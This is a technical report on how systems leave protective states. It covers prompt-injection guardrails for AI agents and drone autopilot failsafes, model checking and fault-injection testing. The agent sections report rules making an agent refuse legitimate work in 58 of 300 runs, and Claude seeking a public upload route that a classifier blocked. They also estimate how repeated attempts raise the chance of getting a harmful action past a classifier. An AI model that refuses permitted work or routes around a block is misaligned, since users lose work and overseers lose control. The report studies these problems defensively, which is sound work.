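A system can also respond to a suspected attack by restricting the agent and then lifting the restrictions in stages. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for such a system with five levels.

| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Everything |
| 1 | Everything except destructive actions |
| 2 | Read, write and run programs, but not use the network |
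| 3 | Read and write |
| 4 | Only read |

A second language model checks doubtful calls. If it classifies a call as unsafe, the system blocks the call and moves the agent up one level. If it attributes the call to an attacker's text, the system also restores the last saved state. After five safe actions in a row, the agent moves down one level.

An agent at level 4 therefore needs at least 4 × 5 = 20 safe actions to get all its permissions back, and more if the judge makes mistakes along the way. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless actions, the agent completes a run of five with probability (1 − f)⁵. That is 90% when f is 2%, but only 50% when f is 13%. If f is higher than that, an agent at level 1, 2 or 3 is more likely to move up a level than down.

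The agent may also have no useful work to do while it waits. If it is at level 4 and its task is to correct a file, it must first carry out five read-only actions. If it tries to write too early, the system's monitoring counts the attempt as a violation, and the five actions would probably start over.

Five harmless actions are weak evidence that the trigger was false. Suppose there is a 9% chance that an attacker is influencing the agent. An agent under attack might still take five harmless actions in 80% of cases, because it also continues its ordinary task, while an unaffected agent might do so in 95%. With these invented figures, five harmless actions lower the chance of a real attack only from 9% to 7.7%. The evidence is even weaker at level 4, where the agent can only read, so its behaviour shows little about what it would do with an email account.

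The gradual return is a better idea than this calculation suggests, because restoring the most dangerous tools last limits the harm of a mistake. But each time the system restores a level of permissions, it also relaxes its checks. It would be safer to keep the stricter checks for a while after each step. The system could also use better evidence to decide when to restore permissions. It labels each piece of text with its source, so a designer could make the return depend on whether the suspicious text is still in the agent's context, or on the user confirming the instruction.

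In tests on 200 tasks with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, Lin and colleagues found that the whole system made a single agent much safer. In the model's faster mode, the share of unsafe runs fell from 51% to 29%, while the share of tasks with a meaningful response fell by only one percentage point. When a second agent reviewed the first one's actions, that second share fell more, from 86.5% to 77.9% overall and from 81.5% to 69.5% in runs without any attack. The researchers attribute the overall fall to blocked unsafe work, but they don't count false blocks separately from justified ones.

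We can't learn much from these tests about recovery after a block. The single agent had at most five steps per task, with one action per step. A block therefore left it at most four actions, which is too few to regain even one level.

### Whether the task survives

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) followed tasks past the blocked call to see whether the agent still finished the job, which is what the user cares about. It tested AttriGuard, a guardrail against prompt injection, on 14 tasks. The agent did each task with clean text, with outside text that agreed with the user's instructions, and with outside text that conflicted with them. Each combination of task and text ran five times with the guardrail on and five times with it off, for 420 runs in total.

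When the text conflicted, AttriGuard blocked 13 actions that the user hadn't authorised. In 12 of those cases, the agent went on to do what the user had asked for. AttriGuard also blocked nine actions that the user had authorised, and the user didn't get the result in any of them.

This is probably because a correct block leaves the right action available, while a false block removes it. If an agent is supposed to pay Alice but a hidden instruction misleads it into paying a stranger, it can still pay Alice after the guardrail blocks the payment. If the guardrail blocks the payment to Alice, any other payment would be wrong. Trying another way is therefore a good response to a justified block, but after a false trigger the agent needs a second opinion on the same action.

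Nine cases from at most 14 tasks are too few for a firm estimate. Even if the cases were independent, nine failures in a row would be consistent with a true recovery rate of up to about 28%. AttriGuard was also useful overall. In the runs with conflicting text, the unauthorised result occurred in 2 of 70 with the guardrail on and 17 of 70 with it off. The authorised result occurred in 47 of 70 with it on and 38 of 70 with it off, a difference that could be due to chance.

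Some guardrails measure how strongly outside text influenced a call, because injected instructions work through such text. Ahad and colleagues also explain that these guardrails block authorised actions because legitimate information arrives in the same way. For example, a user may tell the agent to pay Alice without giving her account number, so the agent looks it up. In 24 matched cases, the researchers moved one such detail from the user's message to the result of a legitimate tool and changed nothing else. This made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both language models used for scoring.

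A guardrail that reads the influential text, such as AgentWatcher, can have the same problem. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 48 actions, authorised or not. In a separate comparison on 200 inputs, it reduced successful attacks from 16% to zero, but also reduced useful results from 60% to 28%.

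### Legitimate work abandoned after a warning

An agent can also react to a warning about one step by giving up on the others. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2027) derives 15 rules from 461 recorded failures of coding agents. Each rule describes a situation, an action to avoid, any exceptions and a safe alternative. Claude Code received the relevant rules as instructions and nothing intercepted its calls, so any refusal was the agent's own.

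The researchers tested the rules on 100 tasks, each with several legitimate steps and one bad one, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a missing file. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on each task three times with the rules and three times without.

| Outcome | Without rules (300 runs) | With rules (300 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 207 | 80 |
| Correct handling of the bad step | 75 | 188 |
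| All feasible legitimate work done | 147 | 126 |
| Refusal of legitimate work | 0 | 58 |
| Complete success | 65 | 105 |

The rules clearly helped overall, but three reviewers who examined their effect on each of the 300 runs found that the rules made the agent lose legitimate work in 55. In 29 of these, the rules also prevented an abnormal action. In 25, the lost work was the only effect, and in one, the rules also caused an abnormal action. The reviewers could see which runs had the rules, which may have influenced their judgement.

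Dai and Wang point out that the fall in completed legitimate work, from 49% to 42%, isn't statistically significant. But the data are compatible with a loss of up to 17 percentage points, and the increase in refusals is far too large to be chance. In 100 of the 129 runs in which the rules prevented something abnormal, the agent still did all the legitimate work. So even a small model can refuse one step and continue with the rest, though not reliably.

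### A limited number of retries

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) describes a guardrail for an agent that operates a desktop computer. When the guardrail blocks an action, it explains why, and the agent proposes another from the same screen state. The run ends after two failed retries, or three blocks in a row. Claude Code allows the same number, but then asks a person to step in.

The researchers used 45 ordinary tasks in which a careless shortcut would do damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the agent could easily delete the rest of the browsing history too. Every task had a safe solution.

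Without the guardrail, the agent finished 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent finished 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the other two runs ended because the retries ran out. One of those two had been unsafe without the guardrail. The other had been safe, so the guardrail turned a success into a failure. It also turned one unsafe run into a safe one, so the number of safe runs didn't change.

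The experiment had too few changes to show whether two retries is the right number, but it does show that the total can stay the same even when a task is lost. More retries might have saved that task, but they would also have given the agent more chances to get an unsafe action past the guardrail in the other run. Asking a person after the second retry would have been a better way to tell the two cases apart.

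The researchers had tested four guardrails on 324 individual actions, and this one did best, judging 79.9% of them correctly. It did much worse on actions from tasks with a tempting shortcut, so its feedback probably gave the agent little help on those tasks, where the agent needed it most.

### False alarms and finished tasks

An agent can still complete a task after a false alarm if the system lets it make a new plan. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six guardrails on simulated household robots. The researchers attached each guardrail in turn to the same agent and gave it 300 safe tasks. They recorded the share of safe instructions each guardrail wrongly intercepted and the share of tasks the agent completed. Some of the guardrails end the attempt, while others report the problem to the planner, which looks for a safe alternative.

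An invented example shows why both measures are necessary. Without a guardrail, an agent completes 200 of 300 tasks. Two guardrails each intercept 30 safe tasks, a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the agent would have completed 20 of those 30. The first guardrail ends every attempt it intercepts, so the agent completes 180 tasks. The second lets the agent try a new plan, which works for half of those 20, so the agent completes 190.

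Wang and colleagues found a trade-off between preventing harm, leaving safe tasks alone and working quickly, and no guardrail was best at all three. The timing of a block also affects how easily the robot can recover. A guardrail that checks the instruction can act before the robot has moved. One that checks each movement can use more information, but it may interrupt the robot halfway through its plan, so the new plan has to start from a half-finished job, perhaps with a pan already on the stove. The researchers also warn that replanning takes time and may still produce an unsafe plan after repeated attempts.

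### When a saved state is out of date

An agent that resumes after a block often starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. Even an intact checkpoint may be out of date, because the agent's environment can change after the checkpoint is saved.

Lin and colleagues' system saves a checkpoint every three steps, containing the files, the length of the agent's history and its protected memory. Restoring a checkpoint undoes changes to these, but it can't unsend an email or cancel a payment. If the agent sent an invoice after the last checkpoint and is then restored to it, its memory contains no record of the invoice, and it may send a second one.

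Other people may also change something while the agent is stopped. Suppose an agent stops at noon while updating a price list, and a colleague corrects three prices by hand at one o'clock. If the agent resumes at two and restores its copy of the file, it overwrites the corrections. Restoring the copy would have been safe at noon, but the checkpoint has no record of the later changes that make it unsafe.

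Permissions can also expire while an agent waits for a person's answer. In this system, permission to use each tool lasts 600 seconds by default, so an agent that waits an hour will have lost all of its permissions, even if the answer is yes. What the user wants may also have changed by then, for instance if the flight the agent was about to book has doubled in price.

Before the agent resumes from a checkpoint, it has to compare the checkpoint with the current state of the files, renew its permissions and check which outside actions it has already carried out. It can make the last check only if the system logs those actions somewhere that a return to the checkpoint doesn't erase. The person's approval should also apply to the action under current conditions, so approval of a payment at noon is weak grounds for making it at midnight.

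### Another route to the same harm

A blocked agent that is allowed to try again may reach the forbidden result by a different route. The guardrail checks calls individually, and an agent focused on finishing its task may treat a block as an obstacle to work around.

Anthropic describes a similar case from its own offices, although it began with a technical failure rather than a block. Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude asked the user what to do.

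The case also illustrates the usual reply, that the guardrail checks the new route as well. This works if the guardrail checks the result of an action and not only its form. In Ahad and colleagues' experiment, too, 12 of the 13 agents that AttriGuard stopped from doing something unauthorised went on to do the right thing, and ending every run at the first block would have lost those 12 tasks.

Repeated attempts add risk when a guardrail sometimes misses a danger, because each attempt is another chance for it to do so. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let 11% of the dangerous commands through. If each attempt at the same harmful result had an independent 11% chance of success, an agent's overall chance would be about 30% after three attempts and about 90% after twenty. The real figures are probably lower, because a classifier that blocks a harmful result once will tend to block it again.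 For the same reason, an agent that is wrongly blocked will tend to be blocked again when it retries.

The number of attempts should therefore depend on how much harm the action could do. If an agent tries to install an unfamiliar package in an isolated test environment, a few more tries are reasonable, since a mistake is easy to undo. If it tries to delete a customer database, the system should ask a person after the first block. The agent might wait a long time unnecessarily if the block was false, but two more attempts would give the classifier two more chances to wrongly allow a deletion that nobody can reverse.

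## Testing whether each protective mechanism can be left

Engineers usually test a protective mechanism by checking that it fires. Testing whether the system can leave the protective state takes more preparation, because leaving may depend on equipment or people unrelated to the trigger. Drone autopilots are good for studying this because two widely used open-source ones, PX4 and ArduPilot, have detailed documentation and handle the same faults differently. Drone pilots call the protective mechanisms failsafes.

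### An inventory of the exits

Testing starts with a table that lists each mechanism's trigger, restricted state and exit condition, and everything the exit needs to work. The one below covers four ArduPilot failsafes, based on ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe*, *Battery Failsafe*, *EKF Failsafe* and *GeoFencing*. The EKF, or extended Kalman filter, is software that estimates the drone's position from several sensors. The first three rows describe copters and the last describes fixed-wing planes.

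| Failsafe | Trigger | Restricted state | Exit condition | What the exit depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | No signal from the pilot for a set time | Flies home or lands, depending on settings | The signal returns and the pilot changes the flight mode | Transmitter, receiver, an attentive pilot |
| Battery | Voltage too low for 10 seconds, or too little charge left | Flies home or lands, depending on settings | The pilot changes the flight mode | Radio link, pilot, enough charge to fly |
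| Position | Two of the EKF's three error measures too high for 1 second | Lands | The pilot switches to a manual mode | Radio link, a pilot who can fly by hand |
| Fence | The plane crosses a set boundary | Flies to a return point | The plane is back inside | Correct position, correct fence map, enough charge |

The last column shows that three of the four exits need the pilot's radio link. Each failsafe has an exit when considered alone, but if the link fails, a drone in the air can't leave a battery or position failsafe that fired wrongly unless a ground station has its own link to the drone.

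Leaving the fence mechanism depends on an up-to-date fence file. One hobbyist took off about 2,000 miles from Alabama with an old fence for that state still loaded. The autopilot immediately detected a breach and turned the plane towards its return point. The pilot tried to change to manual, but the autopilot blocked the switch until the plane was inside the fence, which would have meant flying 2,000 miles. A tester who had written "correct fence map" in the last column would have known to test with a wrong one.

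### What happens when the cause clears

PX4 and ArduPilot differ most in how much they do automatically once the cause has gone. The PX4 column follows PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*.

| What clears | PX4 | ArduPilot |
|---|---|---|
| The radio link returns | During an initial hold, the drone waits for the link. Once it has started to fly home, the pilot has to switch modes | The drone stays in the failsafe mode until the pilot moves the mode switch away and back |
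| The drone is back inside the fence | The pilot can switch modes to take over, and a new breach triggers the inner fence again | On planes, the pilot can change modes again |
| The battery estimate improves | A return that PX4 started because of the distance home continues | The failsafe stays set until a reboot, though the pilot can take control |
| The position recovers | If a satellite fault clears during the initial hold, the mission resumes. Otherwise the return or landing continues | The pilot can use the satellite-guided modes again |

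PX4's initial hold lets a brief fault pass before the drone abandons its mission. For example, PX4 can compare two satellite receivers and react if they disagree for two seconds in flight. With a five-second hold, a disagreement that lasts about six seconds only pauses the mission. If it lasts eight seconds, the drone turns back and flies home, even though the disagreement ends a second later.

ArduPilot's radio failsafe is a latch, meaning it stays active after the signal returns, and some pilots prefer this. In a forum thread, *Expected mode after failsafe recovery?*, one user liked that control never came back at an unknown moment, and that the latch let him notice a loss of signal he might have missed. But he had also just lost a new plane after discovering that moving the mode switch during the outage changes what happens when the signal returns. Some other hobby autopilots return control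 only after the signal has been steady for a set time, or after the pilot moves a stick past a threshold.

The pilot has to move the switch away and back because the autopilot reacts to a change in the switch's signal. Lucid Bots' *C1 Rev. E Flight Operations Bulletin* warns customers that if button A is lit when the failsafe fires, pressing A again does nothing, while pressing B or C returns the drone to its normal mode. A pilot who doesn't know this could reasonably conclude that the drone has stopped responding.

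Documentation isn't always enough to fill in the table. According to ArduPilot's page on fences, copters refuse mode changes during a breach. According to a forum answer in *Flightmode Change After Geofence Breach*, however, the restriction is off by default on copters and exists to satisfy regulators. One simulated flight with the right software version would show which is correct.

PX4 flags a motor as failed if the motor draws too much or too little current for its command, and keeps the flag until the drone disarms. This latch is one of PX4's strictest, with good reason. The response to the fault may include stopping the motor, and a stopped motor can look healthy again. If PX4 cleared the flag automatically based on the same measurement, stopping the motor could itself lift the restriction.

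### PX4's failsafe simulator

Anyone can try these combinations in a web browser with PX4's *Failsafe State Machine Simulation*, which runs the same failsafe code as the drone, in real time. The user chooses a vehicle type and settings, switches conditions such as "position estimate invalid" on and off, and sees which action the code selects. The user can also change the flight mode and move the pilot's sticks.

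To test an exit, a user could start a mission with a satellite failsafe set to fly home, switch the fault on, and switch it off again during the hold. The output should go back to the mission. If the user instead switches the fault off only after the return has started, the drone should keep flying home. The user then has to change modes by hand and check that the code accepts the change. The test takes a few minutes, and a developer can run the simulator locally to check a particular version.

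A way of leaving a protective mechanism that worked before a software update needs testing again afterwards, because updates can change the rules. In an older PX4 manual, *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, a second failsafe that fired while the drone was responding to the first did not get its own configured action. In the current version, the drone takes the more severe of the two actions.

### Model checking a small example

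Testing cases by hand can miss an important one. Model checking automatically covers every possible sequence of events in a simplified model of a system, such as a car that stops after a trigger and asks a remote operator for permission to continue.

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, Stopped |
| Stopped | Waiting |
| Waiting | Waiting, Normal |

Stopped and Waiting are the restricted states. From Waiting, the car returns to Normal if the operator agrees and otherwise stays where it is.

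Engineers write the property to check in a formal language such as computation tree logic. A means "on every possible path from here" and E means "on at least one". G means "at every state along the path" and F means "at some state along it". The weaker of two useful properties is

AG(restricted → EF normal),

or "from every restricted state a return is possible". To check it, the program marks Normal, then marks any state that has at least one marked state among its next states, and repeats this until nothing changes. Waiting gets a mark because Normal can follow it, and then Stopped does because Waiting can follow it. Every restricted state has a mark, so the property holds.

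The stronger property is

AG(restricted → AF normal),

or "return always follows". Now the program marks a state only if all its next states have marks. Waiting can follow itself, so it never gets one, and neither does Stopped. The property fails, and the program prints a counterexample: Normal, Stopped, Waiting, Waiting, and so on forever. The operator never answers.

The stronger of the two properties holds under a fairness assumption, which makes the program ignore any path on which the step from Waiting to Normal stays possible forever but never happens. This means assuming that an operator who can approve the return eventually does.

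The assumption has to be stronger if the radio link can drop out. The model then needs a state called Link lost, which can follow Waiting or itself and can lead back to Waiting. The operator's approval is possible only some of the time, so the designer has to assume that a step which becomes possible again and again eventually happens. Because Link lost can follow itself, the model also allows the link to stay lost forever, so the designer must also assume that it always comes back. If the receiver can break permanently, the weaker property fails too, because a restricted state then has no path to Normal.

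An operator should approve a return only after a false trigger, so the model also needs a variable for real danger and a property that forbids leaving while danger lasts:

AG((restricted and danger) → AX restricted),

where X means "in the next state". Without it, a design that releases every restriction at once would pass.

AF sets no deadline, so it holds even if the operator doesn't answer until next year. A probabilistic model checker can calculate how long the return takes. *Model Discovery and Graph Simulation* (2025) describes earlier work by Mendonça and colleagues, who modelled retries and software circuit breakers as random processes and used the model checker PRISM to calculate the chance of success and the mean time to repair. The car's wait can be calculated by hand. If the operator has a 20% chance of answering in any given minute, the mean wait is five minutes, and about 1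 wait in 87 lasts more than 20 minutes (0.8²⁰ is 1.2%).

Changing the design is often better than relying on the assumption. If the car pulls over to the kerb after 60 seconds without an answer, it always ends up either driving or parked, whatever the operator does, provided it can reach the kerb. If the designer keeps the assumption, someone has to test whether it is true of real operators and radio links.

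### What fault-injection studies measured

Researchers test protective mechanisms by causing faults on purpose, a method called fault injection. Most published studies measure how well a system detects or survives a fault. Several also report "recovery", but the word rarely means leaving a restricted state.

*SLAM-Based Navigation and Fault Resilience in a Surveillance Quadcopter* (2025) tested recovery by cutting the thrust of one rotor in simulated flight. The software detected the fault after 1.3 seconds on average, and the drone "recovered" in 8 of 10 runs, meaning that it landed in an emergency zone, on average 0.65 metres from the chosen spot. Landing is a sensible response to a dead rotor, but in the terms used for false triggers, the drone entered its restricted state and stayed there. With only ten runs, the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 44% and 97%.

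Khan, Ivaki and Madeira, in *A Comprehensive Study on Drones Resilience*, injected 840 faults into simulated PX4 flights. Across ten missions, they tested seven kinds of fault, including frozen, random and extreme readings, in the accelerometers, the gyroscopes or both. Each fault lasted 2, 5, 10 or 30 seconds. Drones completed 10.47% of missions with 30-second faults. Across all durations, they completed 42.5% with frozen accelerometers, which were among the milder faults, and 2.5% with random gyroscope readings.

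This study counts a mission as completed only if the drone neither crashed nor entered a failsafe. It therefore groups a drone that paused safely and could have resumed with drones that crashed. But the design is almost ideal for testing whether drones can leave a failsafe, because every fault ends after a known time. Khan and colleagues would only have needed to also record whether each drone in a failsafe left it after the fault ended, and how long that took.

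*MAVFI* (2021) measures whether a system returns to useful work. The researchers flipped single bits in the software of a simulated drone, 900 times in each environment, and compared flights with and without a program that detects and corrects abnormal values. In the most crowded environment, the faults lowered the share of successful flights by 9.7%. One version of the program recovered up to 89.6% of the failed cases, and another recovered up to 100%. The faults also lengthened the worst flights by 63 to 93%. With the simpler version, the worst flight still took about 20% longer than the worst one without faults.

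The timing of a fault can also decide whether the drone survives. *Avis* (2021) describes a program that makes sensors fail in simulation just as the autopilot changes flight modes. The program found 10 previously unknown bugs in ArduPilot and PX4. The researchers also examined 44 known sensor bugs, about a third of which had serious symptoms. Developers had often assumed the drone could carry out a default response, such as flying home, but the failed sensor made that impossible. Leaving a failsafe is also a mode change, so testers should inject faults at that moment.

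### Chaos engineering

For computer services, the equivalent practice is chaos engineering, which grew out of Netflix's tools for causing failures in its live systems. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025), which describes a program that automates the practice, sets out the usual steps. Engineers define the system's steady state, for example the normal number of successful orders per minute. They predict that the steady state will survive a certain fault, inject the fault, and check whether it does. If it doesn't, they change the system and repeat the experiment.

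The steady state, such as a normal number of orders, is a useful measure of recoverability because it shows that the service is working. A breaker that has closed again shows only that the protective mechanism has disengaged. Recovery time is the time from the end of the fault until orders are back to normal.

Published experiments often leave out that measurement. A small simulation in *Resilient Microservices* (2025) sent 200 requests a second for a minute to a service that depended on another one, which had slowed from 300 to 1,500 milliseconds. Simple retries with growing waits gave a 17% error rate. Adding random delays lowered it to 6%, and limiting the retries and adding a circuit breaker lowered it to 3%. These results are from during the fault, so they don't show how quickly the breaker let traffic back in afterwards.

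*Resilience Evaluation of Kubernetes in Cloud-Edge Environments via Failure Injection* (Chen, Goudarzi and Toosi, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many computers and restarts programs that fail. The researchers injected faults in 11,965 scenarios. Their data include recovery times, but their main results concern performance during the fault. For instance, systems spread between a data centre and smaller local computers responded 80% more stably during network delays than systems in the data centre alone.

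Researchers have recently begun to test software agents in the same way. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies chaos engineering to agents built on language models. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injects faults between an agent and its tools. The faults are modelled on incidents in 1,774 software projects, and each can be permanent, transient or intermittent, which is the variation a test of exits needs. Both studies concern faulty tools, but a researcher could test a guardrail's exit by injecting false blocks instead of timeouts and varying them in the same three ways.

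### What the safety standards ask for

The main functional-safety standards also recommend fault injection. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, recommends it most strongly for functions whose failure would be most dangerous. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends it where a designer claims that a system detects at least 90% of its dangerous failures. In both, the test is mainly meant to show that the mechanism detects the fault and brings the system to a safe state in time. Neither sets a general limit on how long a system may take to return to normal operation after a false trigger.

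The people who design or operate the system have to set that limit. One way is to use the formula for lost time. If a drone has two false triggers per 1,000 operating hours and its owner will accept losing 0.1% of those hours, exits can average up to 30 minutes. A car in a traffic lane needs a much shorter limit because of the danger to other people.

### Six live tests

No published method appears to include every test needed to check that a system can leave a protective mechanism. The sequence below combines bench tests from autopilot manuals, fault schedules from the agent studies, the steady state used in chaos engineering, and load tests used for computer services.

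| Test | Measurement | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A false trigger clears | Time from clearing to normal operation, number of re-entries | Return within the limit, no flapping, mechanism ready to fire again |
| A false trigger persists | Time until another exit works or a person gets an alert, number of attempts | One of the two happens within the limit |
| The exit channel is missing | Time until the system reaches its fallback | Planned fallback reached within the limit, normal exit works once the channel is back |
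| Many units trigger at once | Longest wait, length of the queue over time | Longest wait within the limit, queue empties afterwards |
| Two mechanisms are active together | State after each order of firing and clearing | No restriction ends early, normal operation returns after both clear |
| The danger is real | Number of returns allowed | None |

ArduPilot's manual already has most of a test for whether a drone can leave failsafe after a false trigger clears. With the propellers off, the pilot switches off the transmitter and checks that the drone changes to its failsafe mode. The pilot then switches the transmitter on again, moves the mode switch away and back, and checks that the drone changes mode to match. A tester only has to add timing and some variations, such as moving the switch while the signal is still missing. Turning the fault on and off every three seconds will reveal flapping.

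The tester must also check that the mechanism is ready to fire again. After ArduPilot's battery failsafe fires and the pilot takes back control, the failsafe won't act again on that flight unless someone has set a second, lower threshold. A false trigger early in the flight can therefore leave the drone without protection when the battery actually runs low.

One test keeps a false reading in place and checks whether the system can leave the protective mechanism without relying on that reading. The fault should look plausible. Most software detects a disconnected sensor, but a frozen one, like the vanes on Lufthansa 1829, can pass every check. If the system has no other way out, it should stop trying after its limit of attempts and alert somebody. It fails if it waits silently or keeps trying forever.

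To test the fairness assumption, the tester removes the exit channel, either by cutting the radio link or by letting the request through and blocking the reply. These two failures can look quite different to the software. The system isn't expected to return to normal operation while the channel is missing. It passes if it reaches a planned fallback, such as landing or stopping at the kerb, and if the ordinary exit works again once the channel is back.

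A procedure that lets one car leave a protective mechanism can fail when many cars need it at once, as in the Waymo blackout. If n cars send requests at the same moment and staff can answer A requests per minute, the last car waits n/A minutes. At 20 answers a minute, staff can handle 40 simultaneous requests within a two-minute limit, but with 200 requests the last car waits ten minutes. The company can test this without stopping cars in traffic by sending recorded requests to its real staff. It should keep measuring wait times after the surge ends, because retries can keep the system overloaded, as in metastable failures.

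**Two mechanisms together.** Twelve mechanisms make 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. Either member of a pair can fire first and either can clear first, so there are 264 cases. At five minutes each, they take 22 hours to test, which is easy in simulation but expensive in flight. For flight tests, the inventory helps to identify the pairs that matter most, which are those that share an input and those in which one mechanism removes something the other needs in order to exit.

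In ArduPilot, one protective mechanism can turn off another. According to ArduPilot's *Inclusion and Exclusion Fences*, the autopilot turns off the fence if a copter's position failsafe fires during flight and the copter loses its satellite fix. This is reasonable because a fence is useless without a position, but a tester should check whether the fence turns back on when the copter regains its fix.

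Developers may not have tested such conflicts. In a draft change to PX4's code, *feat(failsafe): document priority axioms, add conflict resolution tests, and A3 fallback notification*, Rpirayesh claims that the rules for conflicting failsafes had no tests and proposes four. One checks that the more severe condition takes priority, and another that the drone lands if it can't fly home because its home position is invalid. The draft also adds a warning to the operator when the software switches to landing in this way, which Rpirayesh claims it used to do silently. All four tests concern which action starts, and none checks what happens when one of the two faults clears.

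A system does better on the other five tests if it leaves its protective state, so the tester also has to create a real danger, or a convincing simulation of one, and try to get the system to resume operation. For example, the tester can place a dummy behind a light curtain and have someone press the reset button. When testing remote staff, the tester has to include some requests they should refuse, without telling them which ones.

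This test also catches a mechanism that isn't working. PX4 can send a drone home when the remaining flight time falls to the time needed for the return. But if nobody has entered the battery's capacity, this failsafe may never trigger, and the software gives no warning. A drone whose failsafe never triggers would never get stuck after a false trigger. The tester should run all six tests on the same software with the same settings, because a change that makes it easier to leave a restriction can also make it easier to leave one that should still apply.

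### How many trials are enough

The 3/n rule of thumb for trials without a failure approximates an exact formula. If an exit fails with probability p, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of n successes in a row falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 300 trials, p is 0.99%, or about 1%.

| Trials without a failed exit | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
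| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the tester then needs about 473 trials in total to get back to 1%. The tester can legitimately repair the fault and discard the earlier trials, but the count then restarts from zero.

An exit that takes too long should count as a failure, since rare long exits can account for most of the lost time. If one exit in 100 is far too long, a tester who runs 300 trials still has a 5% chance of never seeing one.

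The trials also have to be independent. Replaying the same simulated flight 300 times with the same random numbers counts as one trial. If a tester triggers a car's protective mechanism ten times at each of 30 locations, and the result depends entirely on the location, the tester has only 30 independent trials and the bound is 9.5%. Triggering it once at each of 300 locations is much better.

Running 300 trials for each of 12 mechanisms takes 3,600 trials, or 15 days of continuous testing at six minutes per trial. The 66 pairs would need 19,800 trials, or nearly 12 weeks, even with only one order of events per pair. The number of trials matters less in simulation, where they can run in parallel. On real hardware, a team may have time for only 59 trials of each of the few most important pairs, with a bound of 5% on the failure rate.

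Testing many mechanisms also raises the chance that at least one bound is wrong. To be 95% confident that all 12 bounds of 1% hold, the tester needs about 550 trials of each mechanism instead of 300.

For tests with a real danger, a bound of 1% is usually far too weak, because a robot that wrongly restarts once in 100 times with a person beside it would be unacceptable. Evidence that the system will refuse to return to normal operation has to come mainly from its design, such as a formal proof or a second sensor that doesn't share the first one's faults. Trials can then catch mistakes in how the design was built.

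### What simulation misses

Each kind of simulation leaves out something different. PX4's browser simulator runs the real decision code but doesn't calculate the drone's flight. PX4's kill switch stops all the motors, and they start again if the pilot moves the switch back within five seconds. The software can therefore leave the stopped state, but a falling object drops about 120 metres in five seconds (ignoring air resistance), so most drones would have hit the ground by then.

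A flight simulator's settings may differ from the real drone's. According to PX4's *Simulate Failsafes*, some failsafes are off by default when the autopilot runs entirely on an ordinary computer, to make the simulation easier to use. A tester who doesn't know this might conclude that the drone never gets stuck in a particular failsafe, when it was off during the test. Testers can instead connect a real flight controller to the simulated aircraft, so that the controller uses its normal settings.

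Even then, the simulation contains only the faults that somebody thought to include. ArduPilot's manual warns that some cheap radio receivers hold the last stick positions when they lose the signal. The autopilot then can't detect the loss and continues to follow a command that the pilot is no longer giving. Switching off a real transmitter on a workbench reveals this problem in a few seconds, but a simulation would miss it if the simulated receiver just stops sending output.

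Some tests have to take place in the air. PX4's manual explains how to test its detector for failures of the pusher motor, which drives some drones forward. The pilot enables fault injection, flies at a safe altitude and stops the motor by command. The manual also recommends examining the logs of normal flights in the strongest wind the drone will meet, because a working motor that can't keep up with a headwind can look like a failed one. Those logs show how close the detector comes to triggering falsely.

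People also behave differently when they expect a test. An operator who knows that an exercise starts at ten o'clock will answer the first request in seconds. To measure the wait at three in the morning, the company has to send unannounced test requests over several weeks, mixed with real ones. It should mark the test requests in its logs but hide the mark from the operator.
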